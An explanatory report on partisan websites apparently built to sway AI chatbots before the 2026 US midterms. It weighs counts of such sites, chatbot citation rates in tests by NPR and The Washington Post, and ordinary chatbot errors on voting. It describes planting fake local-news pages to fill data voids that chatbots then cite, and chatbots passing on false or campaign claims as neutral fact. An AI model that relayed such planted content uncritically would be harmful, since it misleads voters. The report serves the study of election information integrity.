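VisionHeight reported 37 websites in six states in its blog post. By the time Daniel spoke to Johnson, the firm had traced the operation to at least 14 states and 460 pages. The states were Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin. In at least seven of them, the sites targeted one or more House races.

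The original figure of 37 counts websites, while the figure of 460 counts pages, so the two can't be compared directly. One site can have many pages, and the Kalamazoo Beacon alone had 16 stories. The original 37 sites could account for all 460 pages with about 12 each, but the additional states suggest that there were new sites as well. If each of the 14 states had the usual five or six sites, there would be 70 to 84 in total, with an average of about six pages each. That is well below the Beacon's 16, so the newer states may have had fewer sites or sites with fewer pages, or the page count may have been incomplete.

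NPR's investigation came two weeks after the interview and still covered the group of 37 sites. Sjöstedt examined registration times for those same sites, so the times cannot establish that the same operator ran the sites in the other eight states. That claim is based on VisionHeight's judgement. Even the larger estimate of 84 sites is far below the thousands mentioned in Semafor's item.

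## Were there really thousands of such websites?

There may have been thousands, but no firm appears to have published a count that high. Semafor's item, as Emarat Al Youm translated it, attributes the "thousands" to unnamed cybersecurity firms and gives no exact number or date for the count. The largest documented group of partisan sites built for chatbots before the midterms is the 37 that VisionHeight found.

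Semafor may have relied on a figure that a firm shared privately, or it may have condensed several findings into one sentence. It applies the remark about sites written for AI systems to the thousands of sites, but the firm that made the remark may have meant only the sites it had found itself. If one firm described a few dozen such sites and another counted thousands of some other kind, Semafor could have combined the two findings in a hurried summary, even if neither firm made a mistake.

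To support the sentence, a count would have to include at least 2,000 AI-generated sites that imitated American local news. Several published counts meet some of these conditions, but none meets them all.

### AI content farms

The closest match is a count of 3,006 "AI content farms" by NewsGuard and Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* lists three criteria: a significant share of the site's content is AI-generated, the site does not disclose this, and its layout suggests that human journalists wrote the articles. Pangram's software flags likely sites, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove the false positives. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* dates the figure to March 2026 and adds that the sites were in 16 languages.

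According to The Decoder, the total was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that rate, it would have reached roughly 5,100 to 6,500 by late October, when Semafor's item appeared, so there probably were thousands of AI-generated websites passing as news. But a site could meet all three criteria without covering politics, local news or the United States, and typical names include "Times Business News" and "Business Post". The closest match to Semafor's description among them is a group of 358 sites tied to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in both America and Europe.

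*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) put NewsGuard's total at 1,121 in November 2024, but the criteria then also required strong evidence that a site published without significant human oversight. Dropping that condition lets more sites in, so the rise to 3,006 is not all real growth. The monthly rate is also higher than the yearly growth would suggest. The Decoder reports that the total had more than doubled in a year, but even if it had started that year at zero, 3,006 new sites would average only about 250 a month. Either content farms had recently begun to multiply faster, or the new software was finding older ones that analysts had missed.

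Most of these sites probably exist to earn advertising money. They depend on programmatic advertising, in which software places adverts automatically and the advertiser may never learn where they appeared. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* describes a typical case, which the digital media security firm DoubleVerify named AutoBait. A single group ran more than 200 sites and left its instructions to a language model exposed in their code. The group told the model to put the most shocking points in the first few slides and to inject fear, anger or some other emotion into every paragraph. This could keep people scrolling past adverts, but it would serve no purpose with a chatbot. If anything, chatbots are bad for this business, because a user who reads a summary may never visit the page and see the adverts.

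### Partisan sites for human readers

The often-cited figure of 1,265 "pink slime" sites comes from NewsGuard's *Sad Milestone*, published on 11 June 2024. NewsGuard applies the term to sites that present themselves as neutral local news but have backing from, or ties to, partisan groups or hostile governments. The total covers networks on the American left and right, as well as 64 sites that NewsGuard connected to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow.

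NewsGuard compared the 1,265 sites with the country's 1,213 remaining daily newspapers and concluded that a website claiming to cover local news is more likely than not to be fake. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison leaves out weekly papers, broadcasters and online-only newsrooms. A reader's chance of landing on a fake site also depends on how many people visit each site.

Pink slime sites fit Semafor's words "partisan" and "local news" better than content farms do. There may be more of them now, since The Contrarian puts the total at over 1,600. But most of the 2024 total cannot have been built for chatbots, because many of the sites are too old. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, a study of the Metric Media network, cites research showing that the network grew from about 450 sites in 2019 to more than 1,200 by mid-2020, over two years before ChatGPT's release. Its articles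 on school events and property prices were already largely automated.

The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre, also reported that Metric Media had more than 1,200 sites. Those and Dougan's 64 would make up nearly all of NewsGuard's 1,265, but NewsGuard's total also includes four other partisan networks. So either Metric Media had shrunk by 2024 or the two organisations counted differently.

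Pink slime publishers want human readers in places where elections are close. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) found that 45 percent of the sites targeted communities in swing states. Some publishers find readers on social media. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) examined the California Courier, whose Facebook page promises "statewide and local news". It also describes related sites that used Facebook to spread conservative stories.

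### Election-themed web addresses

The largest count from a cybersecurity firm, Check Point (2026), is of web addresses. The firm searched newly registered domain names for the words "election" and "vote". In January it found about 1,300 containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote". Between 13 April and 14 May it found about 1,140 and 4,010 respectively, which add up to the "more than 5,000" reported in news coverage. Names containing both words may have been counted twice. Unless Check Point screened them out, the total would also include some names that have nothing to do with voting, because "selection" contains "election" and "devoted" contains "vote".

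A registered domain may not have a website. Its owner may be a campaign, a county election office or someone hoping to resell the name. Check Point cautions that the number of registrations does not establish malicious intent, but warns that criminals often use such names for phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords or money. During the 2026 tax season, the company flagged one in ten new tax-related domains as malicious or suspicious. If the same share applied to these 5,150 domains, about 515 would be suspect, and many of those would presumably be phishing pages with no news on them.

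TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) called all of the registered domains malicious in its headline, although the article repeated Check Point's caveat. Someone who read only the headline would think a security firm had found thousands of hostile election websites. Semafor's "thousands" might have a similar origin, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

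The table sets these counts beside VisionHeight's.

| Count | Unit | Test for inclusion | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,006 (March 2026) | AI content farms, in 16 languages | Significant AI-generated content, no disclosure, looks human-written | Human readers, usually for advertising money |
| 1,265 (June 2024) | American "pink slime" sites | Looks like neutral local news, has partisan or hostile-government ties | Voters |
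| About 5,150 (13 April to 14 May 2026) | Newly registered domain names | Name contains "election" or "vote" | Unknown |
| More than 200 | AutoBait sites | One operator, shared AI instructions | Human readers, for advertising money |
| 37 (October 2026) | VisionHeight's network | Linked sites with shared wording and files for AI systems | Mainly chatbots |

### Why the counts do not add up to a total

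The first four rows sum to more than 9,600, but that total isn't useful because it combines working websites with domain names that may have no website. It could also count the same site several times. For example, an AI-written imitation of an American newspaper, run from Russia, could be both a content farm and a pink slime site, and its address might also contain the word "vote".

The counts are also up to two years apart, and sites open and close. Aspen Digital, in a newsletter on AI and the news, linked to a report that 200 AI-generated local news sites had disappeared "in a blink". Other sites may change their purpose. The Austin Chronicle looked into Nexcom Media, which listed dozens of local news sites, mostly in Texas, but could not tell whether its aim was community news, profit or politics. Many of the sites barely covered politics, but an interviewee named Stroud said political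 coverage could come later, once they had built up readers and archives.

A large number of sites can also be the work of a few people. The operator of the network VisionHeight reported registered 36 domains in eight minutes. Recorded Future (2024), another security firm, reported that CopyCop, a network probably aligned with the Russian government, had registered 120 websites in three days. Spin Class' *The Tiny Israeli Start-Up Behind Hundreds of AI Pink Slime News Sites* traced hundreds more to one small company, Prism, which credited the articles to about 40 invented reporters.

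Such websites cost little to make. O'Connor says a NewsGuard analyst set up an AI content farm for $100. AutoBait's operators paid less than $2.25 for each article page, so the 460 pages that VisionHeight eventually reported would have cost less than $1,035 at that price. A few people with a modest budget could therefore have created "thousands of websites."

### How many were partisan and built for chatbots

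The documented number of these American local news sites is 37, and the upper estimate for the wider network is 84 sites. "Thousands" means at least 2,000, which is about 54 times the first figure and 24 times the second.

If the definition includes any election site, there is at least one more, the Ballot Brief. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes it as designed to influence chatbots' answers. Other known sites aimed at AI systems serve foreign governments rather than an American party. They include the roughly 150 sites of the Pravda network and the sites that the political consultant Brad Parscale promised Israel under a contract described in *Israel is paying millions to train AI chatbots* (Quincy Institute, 2026).

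These figures are minimums. Sites written for chatbots may have few human visitors to notice them and complain, and anyone who read about VisionHeight's network in October could have copied it within days. The claim that there were thousands of such sites is therefore unsupported, but it hasn't been disproved.

A site can also end up in chatbots' answers without being built for them. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who reported in Politico's magazine that leading chatbots cite partisan websites. A pink slime site from 2019 may now reach voters through chatbots, even though its owners never planned for that. This makes the 1,265 sites more relevant to what voters read, but it doesn't mean they were written for AI systems.

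### Why the number of sites is a poor measure of influence

Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to chatbots' answers to voters. In tests by The Washington Post, which Werdmuller quotes, Microsoft's Copilot cited one site, the Ballot Brief, in 75 percent of its answers about the election. But a thousand sites could have no effect if search engines never found them, as apparently happened to 15 of the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted.

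Someone planting false claims may not even need a website. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* recounts how a single fake video appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods.

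Once planted pages fill most of the few places in a chatbot's search results, another ten sites about the same candidate can't add much. More sites do help an operator who gives each candidate a separate fake newspaper, since covering another race then takes another site. But one site with a page for every race could cover the same races and would add only one to the count. The citation rate is a better measure than the number of sites. It is the share of test answers in which a chatbot links to a given site or group of sites.

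## How often did chatbots cite these sites?

In late October 2026, ChatGPT linked to VisionHeight's network in 19 of its 37 answers to questions from NPR. Google's Gemini never linked to it when asked the same questions. The Washington Post ran a larger test and found a different AI-built site, the Ballot Brief, in 22 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 75 percent of Copilot's. These rates depend heavily on what the testers asked, so they don't estimate how often ordinary voters came across the sites.

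### NPR's 37 questions

Bot Mutiny reports that NPR drafted the questions and ran them on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. NPR asked each product each question once. Of the 19 ChatGPT answers that cited the network, 17 linked to one of the network's imitation local newspapers and two linked to its state-level sites.

ChatGPT also cited the Wolverine State Report every time NPR asked about the five Michigan council candidates the site covered. Five candidates should have produced more than two citations of a state-level site, so NPR may have asked about several of them in one question or counted the site as a newspaper. Either way, the result fits the data-void theory.

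ChatGPT normally has to search the web to link to sites this new, so it must have searched when answering at least 51 percent of NPR's questions. That is higher than the roughly 42 percent in the test Martinez cites, as expected for questions about little-known candidates.

Gemini cited none of the network's pages. The sites also did not appear on Google's first page of results or in its AI Overview. Gemini declined to answer seven of the questions, so refusals can explain at most seven of the 19 questions on which the two chatbots differed. Luck does not plausibly explain the rest. If both chatbots had been equally likely to cite the network, the chance of all 19 differences going the same way would be about one in 260,000.

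Google's clean result may be partly due to timing, though. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on the first page of Google's search results, above Ballotpedia, a long-established reference site on American elections. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation in that case and acted on it. Google's AI features draw on its search rankings, so if it demoted the whole network before 22 October, Gemini and the AI Overview would have had little chance of finding the sites. The result would then be less reassuring than if Google's products had avoided the sites before the company intervened.

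VisionHeight found one Perplexity answer that cited Tarheel State Report, which shows that a second company's chatbot could pick up the network. One answer can't show how often this happened, and NPR did not test Perplexity, so there is no citation rate for it.

VisionHeight had published its findings eight days before NPR's test, so OpenAI had less excuse than Google would have had in early October. NPR then told OpenAI about the sites and, after the company replied, ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon in all five answers. Five answers is a small sample, since a query with a 70 percent chance of producing the citation would do so five times in a row about one time in six. But the repeated citations make a one-off fluke very unlikely, and any changes OpenAI had made by then had not removed the Beacon from that answer.

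### How precise is 19 in 37?

Nineteen out of 37 is 51 percent. If the answers were independent of one another, the usual formula would give this 95 percent margin of error:

$$0.51 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{37}} \approx 0.51 \pm 0.16$$

The range therefore runs from about 35 to 67 percent. "About half" is a fair description, but the test could not distinguish a chatbot that cites the network in 40 percent of its answers from one that cites it in 60 percent. Gemini never cited the network in its 30 answers, but it could still have a low citation rate. With a 5 percent chance of citing the network in each answer, it would have had about a 21 percent chance of giving 30 answers without citing it.

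NPR warned that repeating a query can produce a significantly different answer. This is a serious problem when interpreting a single answer but less so for the overall rate, because runs that happen to include a citation partly offset runs that happen to omit one. For those 37 questions on those two days, the 16-point margin is, if anything, too wide. Single runs cannot show whether ChatGPT cited the network every time for half the questions or half the time for every question. The five later runs suggest that at least one question was close to the first pattern.

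However, the margin is too narrow for predicting how ChatGPT would answer similar questions. Several of NPR's questions presumably concerned the same race, so ChatGPT would have been choosing from much the same pages each time. In the extreme case, every question about a race would have the same outcome. If the 37 questions also covered only the ten House races with their own fake newspapers, the test would amount to ten observations, with a range of roughly 20 to 82 percent. The appropriate range is probably somewhere between the two.

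The biggest limitation is the choice of questions, which no margin of error covers. NPR already knew about the network and asked about candidates the network promoted. This was a reasonable way to find out whether ChatGPT would use the sites at all, since a random sample of voters' questions might have missed them. But most Americans live in districts that the ten newspaper sites did not cover, and many people ask where to vote or who is on the ballot. Suppose, for illustration, that one election question in 200 resembled NPR's and that the network never appeared in answers to the others. ChatGPT would then cite the network in about one election answer in 400. The rate would still be far higher for a voter in Kalamazoo who asked about affordability.

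ISD's larger dataset has 2,400 prompts and responses, 400 for each model, which would reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points for a rate near one half. ISD tailored its prompts to ten states, chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. An error rate from those states would be more precise than NPR's figure, but it would probably exaggerate the problem nationwide.

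### The Ballot Brief

*How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes a test that The Washington Post ran with the data firm Promptwatch. They used a prompt that any voter might have typed, asking for a guide to the November election that covered every race and the candidates' positions on the biggest issues. They ran it for an address in each of the 3,100 US counties, using chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity.

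The Ballot Brief was ChatGPT's top source in September and also Copilot's most common source. Its founder, Ben Torres Ezrick, had used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates from the web. He previously held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble. According to Werdmuller, he was most recently Rumble's chief marketing officer. Rumble powers Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network.

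Ezrick says he built the site because he was frustrated by searching for information about candidates and wanted voters to have it in one place. He also expected chatbots to be part of the audience. He says he wants to give voters as much information as possible without becoming their only source. The Ballot Brief is a borderline case of a planted website because it was built partly for chatbots, but its owner is known and it does not pretend to be a local newspaper. Werdmuller worries that the site may lean right because of Ezrick's work for Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right, but he gives no example from the site.

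The Post did find mistakes on the site. It credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. It merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and gave several House members the wrong committee posts. Some profiles of members of Congress lacked voting records and wrongly stated that the member appeared to have no campaign website. Ezrick says he strives for accuracy, and he made several changes to the site after the Post showed him its findings.

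The Post's test is a better measure than NPR's of what voters might see in one important way. Its prompt did not name a race that the Ballot Brief was known to cover, so the site had to compete with every other voter guide on the web. The Post's sample was also much larger. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report a total of more than 3,000 guides in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, which suggests that the Post divided the addresses among the six chatbots and collected around 500 answers from each. With 500 answers, the sampling error on ChatGPT's 22 percent would be less than four points in either direction.

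But the Post used a single wording, which happened to describe almost exactly what the Ballot Brief offers. A chatbot asked about early voting hours or one candidate's view on rents would search for different pages. The Post also chose one address per county, so a county with a few hundred voters counted as much as Los Angeles County. If less is written about rural candidates, an AI-built database would face less competition in rural counties, and the national citation rate per voter would be lower than the rate per county.

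Figures from Ezrick, the site's owner, suggest that chatbots also cited it outside the Post's test. He says that Microsoft's AI systems referred to the site more than 680,000 times in a 30-day period in September and October, or about 22,700 times a day. One person's conversation could produce several of those references, but the Post's few thousand prompts can account for very little of the total.

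Duncan and Schaul single out three small sites that shaped the chatbots' answers, none of them in VisionHeight's network. That network was at most two weeks old during the first round in September, which limits the comparison. Still, the result fits the idea that the network's narrow pages appeared mainly when someone asked about the candidates it promoted, while a general request for a voter guide led to a general database.

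### Why the rates changed within weeks

After sharing its results with OpenAI, the Post ran the test again and found that ChatGPT's citation rate for the Ballot Brief had fallen from 22 to 4 percent. Claude, which had relied on established guides from nonprofit organisations in the first round, often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. The two rounds could therefore lead readers to opposite conclusions about which chatbot was more careful about its sources. Anthropic did not explain the change in Claude's citations.

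OpenAI may well have demoted the site, since it says it acts on problems that people report. But ChatGPT's improvement has another possible explanation. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered that Ballotpedia had been blocking ChatGPT. Leslie Graves, Ballotpedia's chief executive, blamed faulty security settings and said the block had been lifted. Duncan and Schaul date the change to the same week that the Post contacted OpenAI. Once ChatGPT could read Ballotpedia again, which has a staff of roughly 90, it would have had less reason to cite a site that one person had built with AI. The two rounds cannot separate these causes.

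The blocked site also helps explain the original 22 percent. A question can have plenty of good material on the web and still be a data void for a chatbot that cannot open the pages. The Ballot Brief then faces much weaker competition than a person searching in a browser would expect, though its owner has done nothing to cause this.

The other two small sites were DecodeTheVote, which uses AI personas to describe candidates' records, and Smarter.Vote, which also tries to forecast results. Smarter.Vote's founder, Jacob Loukota, says AI bots have cited it 1.7 million times, far more than the number of human visitors. He had not planned for bots to use the site and thinks they do so because it cites its sources. His figure isn't comparable with Ezrick's, which covers one company's systems over 30 days. But if he is right that the citations were unplanned, a site can become a major source for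 chatbots without anyone deliberately seeding it.

Chatbots also cite AI-generated sources on topics other than elections. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16 percent of the sources chatbots cited in answers about politics, health and the environment.

### Errors that need no manipulator

Planted websites are only one reason chatbots mislead voters, and probably not the most common. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged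 about 7 percent.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. This is a fair concern about any test run through a developer interface, since voters use the website or the app. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version.

The Post's voter guides had a similar problem with congressional districts. The chatbots failed to give a district for 48 percent of the addresses. When they did give one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, or for about 11 percent of all addresses. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest mistakes, mostly because they seldom named a district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five.

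Nobody had an obvious motive for planting some of the other errors. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude told a voter in Wyoming that the Senate contest was between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova, who were actually running for state treasurer and superintendent of public instruction.

Schaul and Duncan traced one error to its source. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which had the same mistake and labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had used what he called "a small beta site", and he corrected the mistake. A planted claim would reach an answer the same way, through web retrieval from a little-known page, so an investigator looking only at the answer could not tell whether the error was deliberate.

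Local rules make such mistakes more likely. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that election procedures vary between states and often between counties, and that chatbots have to describe them accurately and completely. A correct page about one county's drop boxes can still mislead a voter in the next county.

In August, researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published a brief on their tests of how chatbots handled election disinformation. Hendrix (2026) discussed the tests with Larry Norden, a co-author of the brief, in *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections*. The chatbots pushed back on conspiracy theories about elections, but their answers to questions about elections frequently contained false or inaccurate information. The gap resembles the one NewsGuard found when it asked chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Journalists and officials have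 refuted the famous stories about stolen elections many times, but few people have written about a county's new rule on postal ballots.

Many of the chatbots' links in the Brennan Center's tests were also broken. Norden said a lot of these led to pages that the Trump administration had taken down at the Justice Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect election systems. A broken link is therefore not always evidence that the chatbot made up its source. Removing official pages also leaves other pages on the subject, including any planted ones, with less competition.

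These error rates cannot be compared directly with one another or with NPR's 51 percent, because the testers asked different questions, used different chatbots and counted different things. ChatGPT did badly in NPR's test but fairly well on voting logistics, while Claude did worst on logistics of the three chatbots McQue singles out. A chatbot can give accurate polling hours and still cite sources from unreliable publishers. The tests all show that ordinary mistakes were common enough to mislead many voters even without VisionHeight's network.

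### What a citation leaves out

NPR's count of 19 includes links whether or not the answer repeated the site's message. In the five later runs, ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time, but only some of the answers described Sean McCann as having the most detailed affordability plan.

In the original test, ChatGPT credited McCann with the "Most detailed published affordability plan". That description is harder to judge than a plain falsehood, because whoever ran the Beacon could make it more accurate by publishing more about McCann's plans than anyone had published about his opponents'. The chatbot would then be reporting how much material it had found, but a voter might take the description as a judgement about which candidate cared more.

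An earlier experiment on foreign propaganda provides better evidence on the difference between citing a site and repeating its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used NewsGuard's help to compare chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false narrative as true or did not challenge a false premise in the question. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates. The comparison is rough because the two definitions of failure are not equivalent, but it does show that a chatbot may link to an unreliable site and still give an accurate answer, perhaps because it is citing the site as an example of the false claim.

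Copilot, however, repeated the Ballot Brief's mistake about Husted to the Post, a documented case of a false statement passing from an AI-built site into a chatbot's answer. To establish how common this is, a tester would have to list a site's false statements in advance, ask about each several times, and record whether each answer repeats, disputes or omits the statement and whether it links to the site. Guerra and colleagues did something close to this with their harmless inventions. The test would be harder to apply to VisionHeight's network because much of what it published was praise for candidates, which may not belong on a list of false statements.

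## Is this misinformation or undisclosed campaigning?

"Undisclosed campaigning" describes VisionHeight's network better than "misinformation" does. Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's findings gives no example of a false claim about a candidate, and NPR noted that most of the 37 sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. The clearest deception was that ten of the sites posed as local newspapers while their operator stayed hidden.

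Semafor's word covers several different faults. A page may state something false, or it may state only true things but leave out whatever counts against its candidate, as most campaign leaflets do. It may also pretend to come from a newsroom or hide who paid for it. These faults can occur separately, so a fact-checker who looks only for false statements won't flag a fake newspaper that prints accurate praise of a candidate.

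### Falsehood and concealment in practice

A group of Republican sites had all of these faults. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* describes six sites run by One Nation, a non-profit that works with the Senate Republicans' super PAC. One of them falsely suggested that Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, opposed increasing the Child Tax Credit. Another, the Alaska Navigator, said Senator Dan Sullivan was leading efforts to combat fentanyl. Its only evidence was his vote for a bill that he did not sponsor and that 84 senators supported.

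Other articles misled readers mainly by leaving things out. One Nation's Iowa site warned that the federal estate tax threatened family farms, without mentioning that the tax affects only 0.3 percent of farms. Even if every sentence in such an article were accurate, a farmer who read it would still overestimate the risk.

The Navigator also called itself "independent news". Its domain dates from March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January, added with a tool for generating dummy content. One Nation identified itself as the owner only in small, faint type at the bottom of the site. One Nation doesn't have to disclose its donors, so a reader who found the notice still couldn't learn where the money came from.

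Nobody has reported finding anything like the Child Tax Credit claim on VisionHeight's 37 sites. That doesn't prove the sites were accurate, since NPR's remark about sources was not a fact-check of every article.

The label "openly partisan" can also mislead, because a site can be open about whom it supports and still hide who is behind it. NPR could fairly apply the label to most of the 37 sites, since up to 27 of them did not pose as newspapers. But 17 of the 19 ChatGPT answers that cited the network linked to the imitation newspapers. NPR's questions concentrated on House races, so this pattern might not hold for other questions.

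The links to voting records help readers check claims, but including such links is also standard advice for getting into chatbots' answers. Campaigns & Elections' *Five Ways Campaigns Can Win AI Search*, written by the political consultancy GPS Impact, tells campaigns to link to the public record whenever they mention a vote, because citations make a page look more authoritative to AI systems. An operator who didn't care about accuracy would therefore have had the same reason to include the links.

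Some researchers use "misinformation" more broadly. A well-known typology by Claire Wardle, who studies misleading content online, includes "imposter content", in which someone impersonates a genuine source. The Kalamazoo Beacon came close to this by borrowing the general credibility of local papers, though it did not impersonate a particular one. Semafor's word is defensible on that definition. But most readers would take "repeating misinformation" to mean that chatbots were telling voters false things about candidates, and the evidence on this network doesn't support that.

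### Is the disguise new?

Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns and their allies to optimise their message for chatbots. But she considers it deceptive to pretend to be a news outlet. She said the operator should disclose the funding, or at least that the sites were linked. Disclosing the link alone would stop the sites from passing as independent confirmation of one another.

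Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub pointed instead to the long history of disguised advertising. "There's nothing new under the sun," he told NPR. The two views are compatible, since an old practice can still be deceptive, but Warren's point is a reason not to treat the sites as an invention of the AI era.

Campaign mailers in Michigan are a close precedent. Columbia Journalism Review's *One super PAC’s curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi-news site* analysed 92 mailers about Michigan races from a project of Forward Majority Action, a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures. The mailers cited a site called the Main Street Sentinel 69 times, which made it look as though a local news outlet had confirmed their claims. ChatGPT's links to the Beacon have much the same effect, but the operator doesn't have to print or mail anything,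 and the citation comes from a company that most voters would assume has no stake in the race.

Operatives in both parties defend optimising content for chatbots on the record. Joanna Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee, told the political news site NOTUS that any campaign entity ignoring chatbots "is at risk of falling behind". Kelsie Taggart, a vice president at American Bridge, said the group had begun publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could search easily. American Bridge was one of the groups that did not answer NPR, but its openness about this work is not evidence that it built fake newspapers.

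GPS Impact argues that if a campaign doesn't shape a chatbot's answer, its opponents or outside sources will. It reports that 15 to 20 percent of the citations in answers to common voter questions lead to pages the candidate controls, and that adding more content raised the share to 30 percent or more in its tests. As a consultancy, GPS Impact has an obvious interest in such results. But it advises campaigns to publish more on the candidate's own website, and neither it nor the operatives quoted by NOTUS defend posing as a newsroom.

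### Parties that do well without a disguise

Ossoff's campaign is an example of the open approach. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problem​s* describes research by Evertune, an AI-marketing platform, for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. When the researchers compared Ossoff with his Republican opponent, Mike Collins, chatbots repeatedly returned to Ossoff's issue pages, which the study called "detailed" and "clearly labeled". These pages presumably flatter Ossoff as much as the Beacon flattered McCann, but anyone who follows the link arrives at a campaign website.

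Two European parties have also done well in chatbots' answers, though it is less clear that either tried to. In January 2026, researchers at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) and a partner put 61 questions to five chatbots in four languages, 1,220 queries in all. Each question explicitly asked for a recommendation among Spanish parties. According to UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?*, the chatbots recommended PSOE, the Socialist party of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, more often than any other party in every language and on every platform.

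The conservative People's Party appeared in 96.3 percent of the answers but had a recommendation score of only 28.2. That score can't be a percentage of all answers, because at most about 22 percent of them recommended any party. ChatGPT recommended one in 43.2 percent of cases, Grok in 35.8 percent and the other three chatbots in fewer than 10 percent each.

The idea that PSOE's page format helped comes from an interview with Cristina Aced, one of the researchers. *AI recommends you vote for Pedro Sánchez* (Sànchez Clivillé, 2026) reports her view that the chatbots consulted PSOE's website more than the People's Party's and favour question-and-answer text and tables. UOC's summary does not mention question-and-answer pages. It lists Wikipedia as the main source, with 958 mentions, followed by the newspaper El País with 620.

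Aced may be right about the format, but the study did not isolate its effect. The next most recommended parties, Sumar and Podemos, are also on the left, which suggests that the choice of issues or the models' political leanings contributed. Neither account reports that PSOE wrote its pages with chatbots in mind.

The figure for Reform UK, Nigel Farage's anti-immigration party, comes from Peec AI, which sells analysis of AI search results. The company repeatedly ran 5,000 prompts about British politics over several weeks before the May 2026 local elections. Sylhet Mirror's *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026) reports that Reform appeared in 88 percent of Google's AI Overviews, while the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, appeared in 11 percent of ChatGPT's responses. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for a party in one product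 and the second is for a person in another.

Mentioning a party is also not the same as endorsing it, and any account of the 2026 local elections would have had to mention Reform often. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that the party won roughly 28 percent of the 5,000 council seats contested in England.

A smaller test by MHP Group (2026), a public relations firm, had a different result. In late April, MHP asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude 100 questions about local issues. Labour appeared in 21 percent of the answers, the Greens in 15 percent and Reform in 14 percent. MHP did not test AI Overviews, and a question about bins is less likely to prompt a chatbot to name a party than Peec's question about which leaders were strongest on immigration. Both results could be correct, so the 88 percent figure is a poor guide to Reform's prominence in AI answers generally.

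Peec's Malte Landwehr doubts that Reform's visibility is a coincidence. The AI systems cited Facebook more than any other source, and he says Reform posts the same messages in comments on large numbers of posts. This is his inference, and the party may only have been trying to reach people who read those comments. The comments are open campaigning only if the accounts that post them don't conceal their connection to the party. Reform is not a clear example of such openness, because critics have alleged that it runs networks of social media accounts that spread misinformation.

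### What a chatbot's summary leaves out

People who open a web page may also see a donation button, an "opinion" label or small print about the owner. But the passage a chatbot retrieves to answer a question about taxes rarely identifies the publisher. The Markup reports that ISD found a handful of local-looking sites that named their parent organisation, Lincoln Media, only deep in their privacy policies. A chatbot searching for a candidate's tax plans is unlikely to retrieve a privacy policy.

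The model then rewrites what it retrieved, usually in the same neutral tone it would use to state the election date. GPS Impact advises campaigns to write "language that can stand on its own if lifted into a summary". Such language also makes sense without any sign of who wrote it.

A chatbot can present campaign material as fact even when the publisher hasn't hidden its origin. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* describes AI answers in one state that cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source on economic policy. A television viewer would probably have recognised it at once as an ad.

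The link is the cue about a source most likely to survive in a chatbot's answer, and it shows the publisher's name. If the answer cites Ossoff's website, voters can see from the name that the source is a campaign. But the Kalamazoo Beacon's name is misleading, and it may sway the model too, as the invented newspapers did in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues.

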